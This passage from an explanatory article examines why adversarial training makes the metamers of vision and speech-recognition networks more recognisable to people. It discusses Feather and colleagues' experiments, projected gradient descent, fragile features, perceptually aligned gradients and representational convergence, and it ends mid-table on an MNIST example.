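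The second hypothesis is that generative models, which also estimate how probable an image is, would have invariances closer to human ones. Suppose such a model gives a bear photograph a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ among images of bears and 10⁻¹³ among images of trucks, and gives a noise image 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁻⁵³. If these are the only two categories and are equally common, both images have a 99.9% probability of being a bear. A network that computes only this percentage can't tell them apart, but the generative model's probabilities for the two images differ by a factor of 10⁴⁰. A metamer for the generative model would have to match those probabilities, which would rule out most noise.

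This would work only if the model's probabilities were accurate even for images unlike its training data, which they sometimes aren't. Feather and colleagues saw signs that generative objectives make networks more human-like on small-scale tasks, but in 2023 they knew of no way to build such models with human-level recognition. Jacobsen and colleagues' modified training also included a generative term, which fits a probability distribution to the leftover numbers. They added it together with the second classifier, so their digit experiments don't show how much each contributed.

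## What adversarial training does to metamers

Changing the objective, the training images or the architecture left late-stage metamers hard for people to recognise, but adversarial training made them clearly easier to recognise.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a harder goal. The loss should stay small even after an attacker has altered every example in the most damaging way the budget allows. For a budget ε, the goal is to find

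min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, L the loss, and E the average over examples. The inner maximum describes an attack, which finds the perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum describes training, which adjusts the weights to make that worst loss as small as possible.

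If the worst loss for an image is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can change the network's answer. With the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct category, a worst loss below 0.69 is small enough because p then stays above one half. Nobody can calculate the worst loss exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with a search called projected gradient descent.

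### One training step

Suppose three of the colour values in a photograph of a marmot are 100, 50 and 200, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the L∞ budget is 8 levels. The search starts at a random point within the budget, say 106, 47 and 193. For each value, the computer works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss for the label "marmot", and moves it one step in that direction. If a step is 4 levels and the directions are up, down and up, the values become 110, 43 and 197.

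The first value is now 10 levels above the original, 2 more than the budget allows, so the projection moves it back to the nearest permitted value, 108. The other two are 7 and 3 levels below their originals, which is within the budget, so they stay the same. The search then takes its next step from 108, 43 and 197. With an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation instead. If a step brings the perturbation's length to 4 and the budget is 3, the projection multiplies every change by 3/4.

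After several steps, the network's probability for "marmot" might have fallen from 0.9 to 0.02, which raises the loss from 0.11 to 3.91. The training procedure then updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent, using the perturbed image with its original label. The push on the correct category's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is nearly ten times as strong as it would be for the unperturbed photograph. The weights will have changed by the next time this photograph comes up, so the procedure has to search for a new perturbation.

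A search that follows the slope can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the loss but a distant perturbation would raise it further. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at perturbations about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the final losses were similar, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other slope-following attacks wouldn't find much more damaging perturbations, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that such perturbations could still exist.

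Their best networks were 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks tested. The networks also had to be considerably larger than ordinary recognition required.

### Metamers from adversarially trained vision networks

Feather and colleagues made metamers from five adversarially trained networks, three versions of ResNet50 and two of AlexNet. During training, the attack took seven steps per image, each half the perturbation budget, so together the steps could cross the whole permitted region. The attack pushed each image away from its correct category without aiming at any particular wrong one.

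As a control, they trained other networks on perturbations of the same size in random directions. For the L∞ version, they raised or lowered every colour value by 8 levels, choosing each direction at random. Such perturbations affect a network far less than adversarial ones do. If a score depends equally strongly on all 150,528 values of an image, an adversarial perturbation moves every value in the direction that lowers the score, so the effects add up. In a random perturbation, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical total is smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. The control therefore separates the effect of adversarial directions from that of training on altered images.

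Twenty people took part in the ResNet50 experiment and twenty in the AlexNet experiment, and all did the same 16-category task as before. A pilot had suggested that groups of this size were large enough to detect fairly subtle differences between types of adversarial training.

Metamers from each of the five adversarially trained networks were significantly more recognisable than those from the standard-trained network of the same architecture. They were also more recognisable than those from the matching random-perturbation network, where one existed.

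The table shows how consistent these advantages were across the 20 participants. For each participant, the difference in recognition between two networks was averaged over the stages. The table gives the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation, which equals √(F/20) and is calculated from the F statistics that Feather and colleagues report. It also gives each network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

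| Network and training perturbations | Accuracy on photographs | Advantage over standard training | Advantage over random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 76.1% | – | – |
| ResNet50, random, L2 budget 3 | 76.6% | – | – |
| ResNet50, random, L∞ budget 8/255 | 73.1% | – | – |
| ResNet50, adversarial, L2 budget 3 | 57.9% | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| ResNet50, adversarial, L∞ budget 4/255 | 62.4% | 4.5 | no matching control |
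| ResNet50, adversarial, L∞ budget 8/255 | 47.9% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| AlexNet, none | 56.5% | – | – |
| AlexNet, random, L2 budget 3 | 58.0% | – | – |
| AlexNet, random, L∞ budget 8/255 | 57.7% | – | – |
| AlexNet, adversarial, L2 budget 3 | 41.9% | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| AlexNet, adversarial, L∞ budget 8/255 | 29.7% | 2.3 | 2.5 |

Even the smallest ratio, 2.3, means that nearly every participant did better with metamers from the adversarially trained network. The ratios don't measure how many more metamers people recognised, since a small advantage that was nearly the same for every participant would also produce a high ratio.

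The accuracy column shows that adversarial training made networks worse at recognising ordinary photographs, so higher accuracy can't explain why their metamers became more recognisable. The adversarially trained AlexNet with the L∞ budget classified fewer than a third of ordinary photographs correctly, but its metamers were still easier to recognise than those of the standard AlexNet.

### How recognisable the late stages became

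With every type of adversarial training, people still recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural photographs. A follow-up experiment with AlexNet gives a rough idea of how much the training helped. To compare two sets of metamers that people recognised about equally well, Feather and colleagues chose the last of the eight stages (the final scores) of an adversarially trained network and the third stage of one trained on random perturbations. People recognised metamers from the last stage of the random-perturbation network no better than chance.

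The 16-way choice inflates these results, because a partial impression can narrow the options. Four of the categories (bear, cat, dog and elephant) are four-legged animals. Someone who could tell only that an image showed one of these animals would guess correctly a quarter of the time. A score of 25% could therefore mean that people recognised about one image in five and guessed blindly at the rest, or that they recognised none of the objects but could always narrow the options to four.

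The follow-up experiment helps distinguish between these possibilities. Its 40 participants also saw natural photographs and metamers from the last stage of the random-perturbation network, and Feather and colleagues checked whether people agreed about which individual images were recognisable. They used half of the participants' answers to pick the 50 most and 50 least recognisable metamers, then compared recognition of these two sets in the other half. For the adversarially trained network, the first set was again recognised more often. Some metamers were categorised correctly by every participant who saw them and others by none, although all of these came from photographs that people always recognised.

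The intermediate scores therefore average over metamers that differed in how recognisable they were. For some photographs but not others, the adversarially trained network's last stage seems to preserve enough of what people use to recognise them, at least when choosing among 16 categories. People did not reliably agree about which metamers from the random-perturbation network's last stage were more recognisable, as one would expect if they were guessing.

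### Perturbing a sound or its cochlear representation

Speech provides a stricter test, because guessing among 793 words almost never succeeds. Feather and colleagues' auditory networks use a simulated cochlea to convert the sound waveform into a cochleagram, which shows how much energy each frequency band contains over time. Perturbations can be applied to either the waveform or the cochleagram, and the researchers trained networks both ways.

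The simulated cochlea passes two seconds of sound through 211 filters, extracts the slowly varying strength of each filter's output, and raises that strength to the power of 0.3 to imitate compression in the inner ear. A band that was 100 times as strong as another is then only about four times as strong. The resulting cochleagram has 390 time points for each filter. Some altered cochleagrams don't correspond to any possible sound, but they can still be used to train the later stages.

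The perturbations were small compared with the speech. The waveform consists of 40,000 numbers with a root-mean-square size of 0.1, so its L2 norm is 0.1 × √40,000 = 20. With an L2 budget of 1, the perturbation's norm is at most a twentieth of that, so the speech is at least 26 decibels above it. The researchers couldn't guarantee that people would never hear such perturbations, but thought they were unlikely to be noticeable.

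Each experiment again had 20 participants. The table shows the advantage over standard training for both networks, expressed as before. The second column compares the signal's size with that of the largest permitted perturbation.

| What training perturbed | Signal relative to perturbation | CochResNet50 | CochCNN9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform, L2 budget 0.5 | 32 dB | 0.7 | not tested |
| Waveform, L2 budget 1 | 26 dB | 0.1 (not significant) | 3.2 |
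| Waveform, L∞ budget 0.002 | 34 dB | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Cochleagram, L2 budget 0.5 | 38 dB | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Cochleagram, L2 budget 1 | 32 dB | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Training on perturbed waveforms helped significantly in every case but one of the five, CochResNet50 with an L2 budget of 1. Half that budget gave this network a modest but significant gain, so a larger budget doesn't always help. The same budget had a very consistent effect on CochCNN9. The CochResNet50 version that showed no gain over standard training still had more recognisable metamers than the version trained on random perturbations of the same size. Random perturbations may therefore have made that network's metamers slightly less recognisable than standard training did.

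Training on adversarially perturbed cochleagrams helped in every case. When the same people heard metamers from both kinds of network, they recognised significantly more of those from the cochleagram-trained one. This difference was 1.8 times its standard deviation across participants for CochResNet50 and 0.8 times for CochCNN9. The table alone doesn't show the difference for CochCNN9, because its figures measure how uniform each gain was rather than its size. Random cochleagram perturbations did not have the same benefit. People still couldn't recognise many of the late-stage metamers after either kind of adversarial training.

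Feather and colleagues suggest that perturbing an intermediate stage may sometimes improve a network's invariances more than perturbing its input. This is plausible, but a budget of 1 on the cochleagram isn't equivalent to a budget of 1 on the waveform, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the perturbation's location from that of its effective strength. The CochResNet50 results are evidence against the idea that waveform training just needed a larger budget, because doubling the budget removed the gain.

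The auditory experiments suggest that, at least for speech, stronger random perturbations would not have matched the effect of small adversarial ones in the right directions. The random perturbations in the control were very mild because they had to fit within an adversarial budget. But the standard-trained auditory networks had already learned from speech mixed with other sounds, at levels from 10 decibels below the speech to 10 decibels above it. That noise was far stronger than any of the adversarial perturbations, yet people still couldn't recognise the networks' late-stage metamers.

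### Whether smoothness explains the improvement

Metamers from adversarially trained networks look less like noise than those from standard-trained ones. Standard-trained networks may give too much weight to fine detail, so adversarial training might make metamers easier for people to recognize merely by making them smoother. Feather and colleagues tested this by leaving a standard-trained AlexNet unchanged and making its metamers smoother while generating them.

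They added a penalty called total variation, which sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. For a row of pixels 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty is 3 × 0.6² = 1.08. For 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. The search favours gradual changes over speckles, as long as the activations still match. A second penalty discouraged extreme pixel values.

The researchers tested smoothness fairly. They used a stronger smoothness penalty for later stages, following the earlier work on reconstructing images from activations, and adjusted the penalty on pixel values by eye to make sample images as recognisable as possible. When the results looked too grey, they also tried a search with steps 16 times as large. They couldn't increase the smoothness penalty indefinitely because, at the strongest setting, only 2 of 400 images from AlexNet's first stage passed the test for a metamer.

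Twenty people then tried to recognise the results. The penalties made the standard-trained network's metamers significantly more recognisable with both step sizes, so fine noise causes part of the difficulty. But people still recognised metamers from an adversarially trained AlexNet better, although those were generated without a penalty. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't reproduce the benefit of adversarial training. Other explanations based on fine detail remain possible, because a network can learn to ignore or respond to fine patterns in more complicated ways than a penalty on neighbouring pixels can imitate.

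### Robustness as a predictor

If metamers became more recognisable because networks became robust, the most robust networks should have the most recognisable metamers. To measure robustness, Feather and colleagues attacked each network with a 64-step search in each of the two norms. They then divided its average accuracy under the two attacks by its accuracy on unaltered images. A network that classifies 60% of unaltered images correctly and averages 30% under attack would score 0.5.

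Across 26 vision networks, this score had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with people's recognition of final-stage metamers. Across 17 auditory networks, the correlation was 0.63, measured with metamers from the last convolutional stage because people recognised too few from the final stage. Both correlations were significant, but Feather and colleagues attribute them mostly to the difference between adversarially trained networks and all the others.

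A correlation like this can arise even if robustness and recognisability are unrelated both among the adversarially trained networks and among the rest. Nine of the 17 auditory networks were adversarially trained. If those nine ranked above the other eight on both measures, but the order within each group were random, the correlation would average 0.75. The observed correlation is only 0.63, so the difference between the groups could explain it alone. Only five of the 26 vision networks were adversarially trained, and the same calculation gives about 0.47. The observed correlation of 0.73 is higher, so robustness and recognisability may also have been somewhat correlated among the other 21 networks. Five adversarially trained vision networks are too few to show whether the more robust ones tend to have more recognisable metamers.

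Feather and colleagues tested 25 adversarially trained vision networks: all eight in RobustBench's ImageNet ranking for L∞ attacks, and 17 others from the same sources. They included ResNets of several sizes, small networks designed for mobile phones, and transformers. Some were trained with L∞ perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and 11 with an L2 budget of 3. The networks differed considerably in both their robustness and how recognisable their final-stage metamers were, but the correlation between the two was only 0.31 and not statistically significant (p = 0.099).

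With a sample of only 25 networks, the 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from about −0.1 to 0.63, by a standard approximation. The result makes a very close relationship unlikely, but it is compatible with no relationship or a moderate one. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would fail to detect it about 70% of the time. The networks also weren't fully independent, since 16 came from a single project and several shared an architecture, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

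Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but that robustness itself doesn't drive the effect. The experiments with random perturbations strongly support the first claim. The 25 networks can't establish the second on their own, but a comparison of LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet supports it. These two networks were about equally robust but differed greatly in how recognisable their metamers were.

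Only the highly robust CIFAR-10 networks in Salvatore and colleagues' study produced recognisable samples. This need not contradict the previous point, because those samples only had to receive a confident label, while metamers have to match a photograph's activations. The study also included networks with no robustness, and robustness could matter over such a wide range and still be a poor guide to differences among networks that have all had adversarial training.

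Resistance to other kinds of image changes doesn't predict metamer recognisability any better. The two benchmarks of this resistance had correlations of −0.16 and −0.17 with recognisability. Feather and colleagues describe one as a test of accuracy on photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and compression. The other uses 17 kinds of altered images, including sketches and silhouettes, and measures whether a network gets the same images right as people do. With 26 networks, the confidence intervals for both correlations have upper limits of only about 0.25. Networks that score higher on either benchmark are therefore unlikely to have much more recognisable metamers.

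## Why adversarial training might have this effect

Adversarial training requires a network to ignore more than standard training does, because the network has to give the same answer to a photograph and to every slightly perturbed version of it. Yet it also makes a network less likely to confuse a bear with a patch of noise. This is puzzling because the attacks stay within a small region around each photograph, and the noise-like metamers of standard-trained networks lie far outside it. Feather told MIT News in 2023 that the training has a big effect, "but we don't really know why it has that effect".

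### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial examples to patterns that help identify a category but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the label y is +1 for bears and −1 for everything else, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful when this average stays positive even after an attacker perturbs each image in the most damaging way the budget allows. Standard training rewards any useful feature, whether or not people can see it, so networks come to rely on fragile ones.

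A small linear classifier shows what adversarial training does to such features. Suppose the classifier adds up one strong feature with a weight of 1 and 100 weak features with weights of 0.05 each, and outputs "bear" if the total is positive. For a typical bear, the strong feature is 0.5 and each weak feature is 0.05. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can change every feature by up to 0.1.

| Input | Strong feature | 100 weak features | Total |
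|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.15 |
| Random changes of ±0.1 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.25, give or take 0.05 | 0.75, give or take 0.11 |

The attacker reverses the weak features' contribution but removes only a fifth of the strong feature's. Setting the weak features' weights to zero raises the total under attack from 0.15 to 0.4, so adversarial training favours dropping them. Random changes mostly cancel out across the 100 weak features, so these features remain almost as helpful, and training on such changes does little to reduce their weights. This may be why random perturbations of the same size did not make metamers more recognisable.

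Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed a task of this kind in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and each of many others is only slightly related to it. The average of the weak features is almost always right, so a classifier can exceed 99% accuracy by using them. But an attacker who can shift each weak feature by twice its average value can make them point to the wrong category. A classifier's accuracy under this attack is at most 19 times (0.95/0.05) its error rate on unaltered inputs, so one that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can't exceed 19% under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both. A similar trade-off may explain why adversarially trained networks do worse on ordinary photographs.

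### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To show that real photographs contain predictive but fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that people would consider mislabelled. They perturbed each photograph slightly until a standard-trained network put it in a different category, then labelled it with that category. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels, using CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet.

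| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like to people will call real dogs cats, which lowers its test score. The network could only have learned to recognise real cats from the perturbations. With random labels, some visible information might leak into the perturbations, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that found a small amount of leakage.

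In another experiment, they used an adversarially trained network to make training images. They altered a randomly chosen photograph until its activations in the network's second-to-last layer matched those of a target photograph, then gave it the target's label. These images are essentially model metamers that start from a photograph instead of noise. A new network trained on them in the standard way did well on ordinary test images and resisted attacks, although it had never encountered an attack during training. When they made the images with a standard-trained network instead, a new network trained on those images was accurate but had almost no robustness.

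A network can therefore gain some robustness just from the features available in its training images. Ilyas and colleagues measured accuracy and robustness but not human recognition. The same design could test the metamer effect more directly. If people could also recognise metamers from the network trained on the altered photographs, the choice of features would explain the benefit, and the attacks would matter only as a way of selecting those features.

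Fragile features probably don't account for all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit these features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Fragile features may also not be fully separate from visible ones. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some fragile features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns that people can interpret.

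### Why dropping features is not enough

A network that drops a feature becomes invariant to it. Suppose one stage of the linear classifier has two activations, one for the strong feature and one for the sum of the weak ones. Before adversarial training, a metamer for this stage has to match both. If training then removes the weak sum, a metamer has to match only the strong feature. This adds new metamers to the old ones without making any of them easier to recognise.

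The outcome can be better for the final score, because the features can compensate for one another in it. The typical bear scores 0.75, but so does an input with a strong feature of −0.5 and weak features of 0.25, since −0.5 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.75. If people look only at the strong feature, they see a bear in the first input but not in the second. Once the weak features have no weight, every metamer must have the same strong feature as the original, so people see a bear in all of them. The classifier has as many invariances as before, in the sense that inputs can still vary in 100 of 101 directions without changing the score, but an invariance that people share has replaced one that they lack.

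This exchange helps only if the features that survive a small attack are the ones people use, which isn't guaranteed. For example, the average colour of a photograph survives such an attack, but few people could recognise a bear by it.

The account also does not easily explain why late-stage metamers rarely transfer between standard-trained networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on their seemingly mislabelled images and found that the architectures that learned more from these images were also more susceptible to adversarial examples made with the original network. Networks therefore seem to share many fragile features. If these features alone determined whether a network recognised a metamer, networks should often recognise each other's metamers.

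Perhaps adversarial training also makes networks use more of the visible cues. Once a standard-trained network identifies bears correctly and confidently by their fur, its loss on bear photographs is so low that it learns almost nothing more from them. Under attack, the network would seldom be so confident, and its loss would stay high enough for it to keep learning other cues that survive the attack, such as the outline. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how training a network to have extra invariance could make it respond to more of what people see.

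### Gradients that follow visible structure

An input gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel would alter the network's loss or score. Tsipras and colleagues displayed these gradients as images and found that they followed visible structure much more closely in adversarially trained networks than in standard-trained ones. This matters for metamers because the search uses such gradients to adjust the noise.

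In the linear classifier, the search changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and that change is multiplied by the weight again in the total, so each feature contributes in proportion to its squared weight. With 10,000 weak features instead of 100, the weak ones together contribute 25 times as much as the strong one (10,000 × 0.05² = 25, compared with 1² = 1). About 96% of the required increase then comes from features people don't see, and the one they do see hardly changes. If adversarial training has removed the weak features, the search has to change the strong one.

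Ilyas and colleagues derived a similar result for telling apart two bell-shaped clouds of points. The best standard classifier divides the average difference between the clouds along each feature by the variance of that feature. Suppose the averages differ by 1 on the first feature and by 0.1 on the second, and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The weights are then 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the classifier relies mainly on the smaller difference because it is so consistent. In a slightly simplified version of the problem, adversarial training replaces each variance v with

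v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the two variances become about 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The gradient, which points in the direction of the weights, used to be 79 degrees away from the line joining the centres of the two clouds and is now only 35 degrees away. Moving an input along the gradient thus does more to make it resemble a typical member of the other category.

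Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran a test very close to the metamer test on real networks, but without participants, in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They altered one image until its activations in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50 approached those of a target image. The result often still looked like the starting image when the network had standard training, but with an adversarially trained network it looked like the target, even if the search began from noise or the target belonged to a category absent from training.

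When Engstrom and colleagues limited how much an image could change, the standard-trained network's activations approached those for the target image after only a small change. The adversarially trained network's activations came close only when the permitted change was much larger than the perturbations allowed in training, so the effect of adversarial training extends well beyond that range. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that training a network to ignore perturbations that people also ignore encourages it to use features similar to those people use. Their images illustrate the effect that Feather later measured more than they explain it, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, warned that claims about the human-like perception of robust networks rested mostly on such visualisations.

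### How one invariance can displace another

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposes a reason for the change in gradients. Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all images. A perturbation can either move an image along this surface towards other natural images or move it off the surface. The paper argues that robust training mainly makes networks less sensitive to movements off the surface.

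The two-weight network introduced earlier illustrates this argument. It computes w1·x1 + w2·x2, and in natural inputs x1 and x2 are always equal, so any weights that add up to 1 give perfect answers. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can shift the output by ε·√(w1² + w2²), which is 2.24ε for network B (2, −1) but only 0.71ε for network A (0.5, 0.5). Adversarial training therefore favours A. It can't reduce the weights much further without causing errors on natural inputs, because the network has to respond correctly when x1 and x2 rise together. Making the network insensitive to movements off the surface doesn't cause such errors.

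This changes which inputs are metamers. For B, (3, 4) is a metamer of (2, 2), because 2×3 − 4 = 2. Its average is 3.5 instead of 2, so if people respond to the average, they will see a different object. For A, every metamer of (2, 2) has an average of 2. Requiring the model to ignore small perturbations has replaced an invariance to a visible change with an invariance to a difference that never occurs in nature. It has also removed the influence of the random starting weights, because only one pair of weights gives perfect answers with the smallest possible sensitivity. This fits Feather and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training removes some idiosyncratic invariances.

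Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random perturbations, a network is less sensitive to movements off the surface exactly to the extent that its gradient lies along the surface. To test this on CIFAR-10, they estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They measured how much random movements along and off the surface changed the output of ResNet18 networks. As training emphasized robustness more, sensitivity to movements off the surface fell first, while sensitivity to movements along it stayed roughly constant. With still more emphasis, both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

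The researchers also compared each gradient with one from a diffusion model, a generative model that can estimate how to change an image to make it more probable. The two were most similar, as measured by LPIPS, at an intermediate level of robustness. This could help explain why the most robust networks don't reliably have the most recognisable metamers, and perhaps why doubling the waveform budget removed the gain for CochResNet50. However, LPIPS is itself based on a network's activations, and the researchers did not test human recognition. They also acknowledge they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training has this effect in deep networks.

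If this argument is right, random perturbations should help too, provided they are strong enough. Those in the metamer experiments were kept within the size limit used for adversarial ones, which would explain why they did little. Srinivas and colleagues found better-aligned gradients in networks trained for randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an input. Training auditory networks with loud background noise did not make their late-stage metamers recognisable. This may not contradict the prediction, because the noise consisted of other sounds, which don't necessarily vary in all the unnatural directions that white noise does.

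Some causal evidence links gradients to robustness. Srinivas and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Ganz and colleagues in which training networks to have more perceptually aligned gradients made them more robust. An equivalent test for metamers would train networks to have such gradients without using adversarial attacks, then ask people what the metamers showed.

### Less reliance on fine patterns

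Adversarial training might also work by making networks less sensitive to fine patterns. If a network ignored fine detail but responded to coarse structure, its metamers would show the coarse structure of a photograph under fine noise left over from the start of the search. People can often recognise an object under such noise.

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, studied units at the stage of a network that best predicted recordings from the primary visual cortex of macaques. They presented striped patches in ten widths, ten orientations and ten phases, and recorded the stripe width that produced the largest response in each unit. They then compared the distribution of these preferred widths with published data from cells in the primary visual cortex of macaques.

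A large proportion of units in standard-trained networks preferred very fine stripes, but relatively few of the monkeys' cells did. Adversarial training brought the networks slightly closer to the monkeys, raising their similarity score from 0.763 to 0.817 for ResNet50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for ResNet18. The scores varied between repeated simulations with standard deviations of 0.032 to 0.039, so the increase was about 1.5 standard deviations for ResNet50 and 0.5 for ResNet18. Many units in the adversarially trained networks still preferred the finest stripes.

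Kong and colleagues also examined how the variation in a stage's responses to natural images is distributed across independent directions. When these directions are ranked from most to least variance, the variance along the nth direction in the visual cortex is roughly proportional to 1/n. A slower decline means that more of the variation encodes fine details, and in theory tiny changes in the image can then change the response a lot. The variance declined slightly faster in adversarially trained networks than in standard-trained ones, but still much more slowly than in the monkeys.

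These measurements are consistent with the metamers looking less like noise, but they come from a relatively early part of each network, whereas the worst metamers come from late stages. A first stage with human-like filters isn't enough, since VOneAlexNet has one and its metamers were much less recognisable than LowpassAlexNet's. Adding smoothness to the search gave only part of the benefit of adversarial training. The explanation would also need an auditory version, because adversarial training helps with speech too.

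A preference for shape over texture doesn't explain the effect. Networks trained on stylised photographs rely more on shape, but their metamers were no more recognisable than those of standard-trained networks. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that benchmarks of texture preference were among the strong indicators of accuracy under attack, but also that more human-like vision networks are not always more robust.

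### Straighter responses to video

Adversarially trained networks also resemble people in how their responses to a video change over time. As a video plays, the activations at a stage of the network trace a path. *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) measures how much this path bends by subtracting each frame's activations from the next frame's and calculating the angle between successive differences. If three frames produce (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the angle is 0 degrees. If the third produces (1, 1) instead, the angle is 90 degrees. Earlier experiments had indicated that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in the raw pixel values.

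Harrington and colleagues found that adversarially trained recognition networks represented videos along straighter paths than their standard-trained counterparts did, measured at the layer the researchers used as the network's output representation. Most of the adversarially trained networks made the paths straighter than they were in the pixels, whereas standard-trained networks generally made them more curved. In a comparison of two ResNet50 networks, the adversarially trained one also gave the correct label a steadier probability from frame to frame. Networks designed to resist blur and other common damage and networks with anti-aliasing filters did not straighten videos in this way. The effect also did not extend to networks trained to outline objects or predict the next frame.

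Straightness is therefore fairly specific to adversarial training for recognition, as a good candidate should be. But a network can have straight paths and still have invariances that people lack. A stage that output only the average brightness of each frame would give a perfectly straight path for any video that steadily brightened, while ignoring everything else in it. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Harrington and colleagues tested, those with straighter paths also tended to be more accurate under attack, so straightness may be as poor a guide to recognisability as robustness is. The researchers did not compare straightness with people's recognition of metamers, though. They suggest that adversarial training may straighten videos by giving networks more meaningful features, in which case straightness would be another consequence of that change rather than its cause.

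### Whether robust networks converge on one solution

If adversarial training removes the freedom that leads to private invariances, separately trained networks should become more alike. According to *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), a 2022 paper by Jones and colleagues found that robust convolutional networks trained on ImageNet used similar features and had similar activations regardless of architecture, so that studying one could stand in for studying the others. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) likewise found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 led to many shared invariances, even between ResNets and VGG networks.

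Klabunde and colleagues compared networks with L2 training budgets from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, activations in the second-to-last layer became more similar between networks as the budget grew, by four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-category version of ImageNet, most measures showed no clear trend. However, two robust networks agreed on the label of an ordinary photograph less often than two standard-trained ones did.

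The result was different for metamers. Klabunde and colleagues altered a photograph of one category until it produced nearly the same activations in a network as a target photograph from another category, then showed the altered image to a second network. The two networks gave it the same label more often when the training budget was larger. This is consistent with a loss of private invariances, and it extends the metamer-transfer result to a range of budgets. But with larger budgets, the altered images also showed more of the target's features, so even networks with little else in common might have agreed about them more often.

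The disagreement about ordinary photographs seems to arise mainly in the last step, where a network turns its activations into category scores. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of the most robust ImageNet networks and trained only the new layer on ordinary photographs, the networks generally agreed more often than either the original robust networks or the standard-trained ones, but lost some accuracy and robustness. Final layers may therefore add differences that the preceding stages don't have, which could partly explain why final-stage metamers vary so much in recognisability among adversarially trained networks. Comparing those networks again using metamers from the second-to-last layer would help test this explanation.

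## How adversarial training can make a network ignore differences people see

Adversarial training assumes that no change within the budget alters what an image shows, but the budget limits only how much the pixel values change. If a permitted change makes people see a different category, training still rewards the old label, which teaches the network to ignore a difference that matters. The clearest evidence comes from handwritten digits.

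### A bar that turns a 1 into a 7

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose a 1 is a white stem of 40 pixels on a black background, and adding a bar of 20 pixels at the top would make it a 7. Besides the L2 and L∞ norms, researchers use the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much.

| Change to the 1 | L0 | L2 | L∞ | What people see |
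|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a white bar | 20 | 4.5 | 1 | A 7 |
| Add a bar at 0.4 and fade the stem to 0.6 | 60 | 3.1 | 0.4 | A greyish 7 |
| Raise the background to 0.45 and fade the stem to 0.55 | 784 | 12.6 | 0.45 | A 1 with low contrast |

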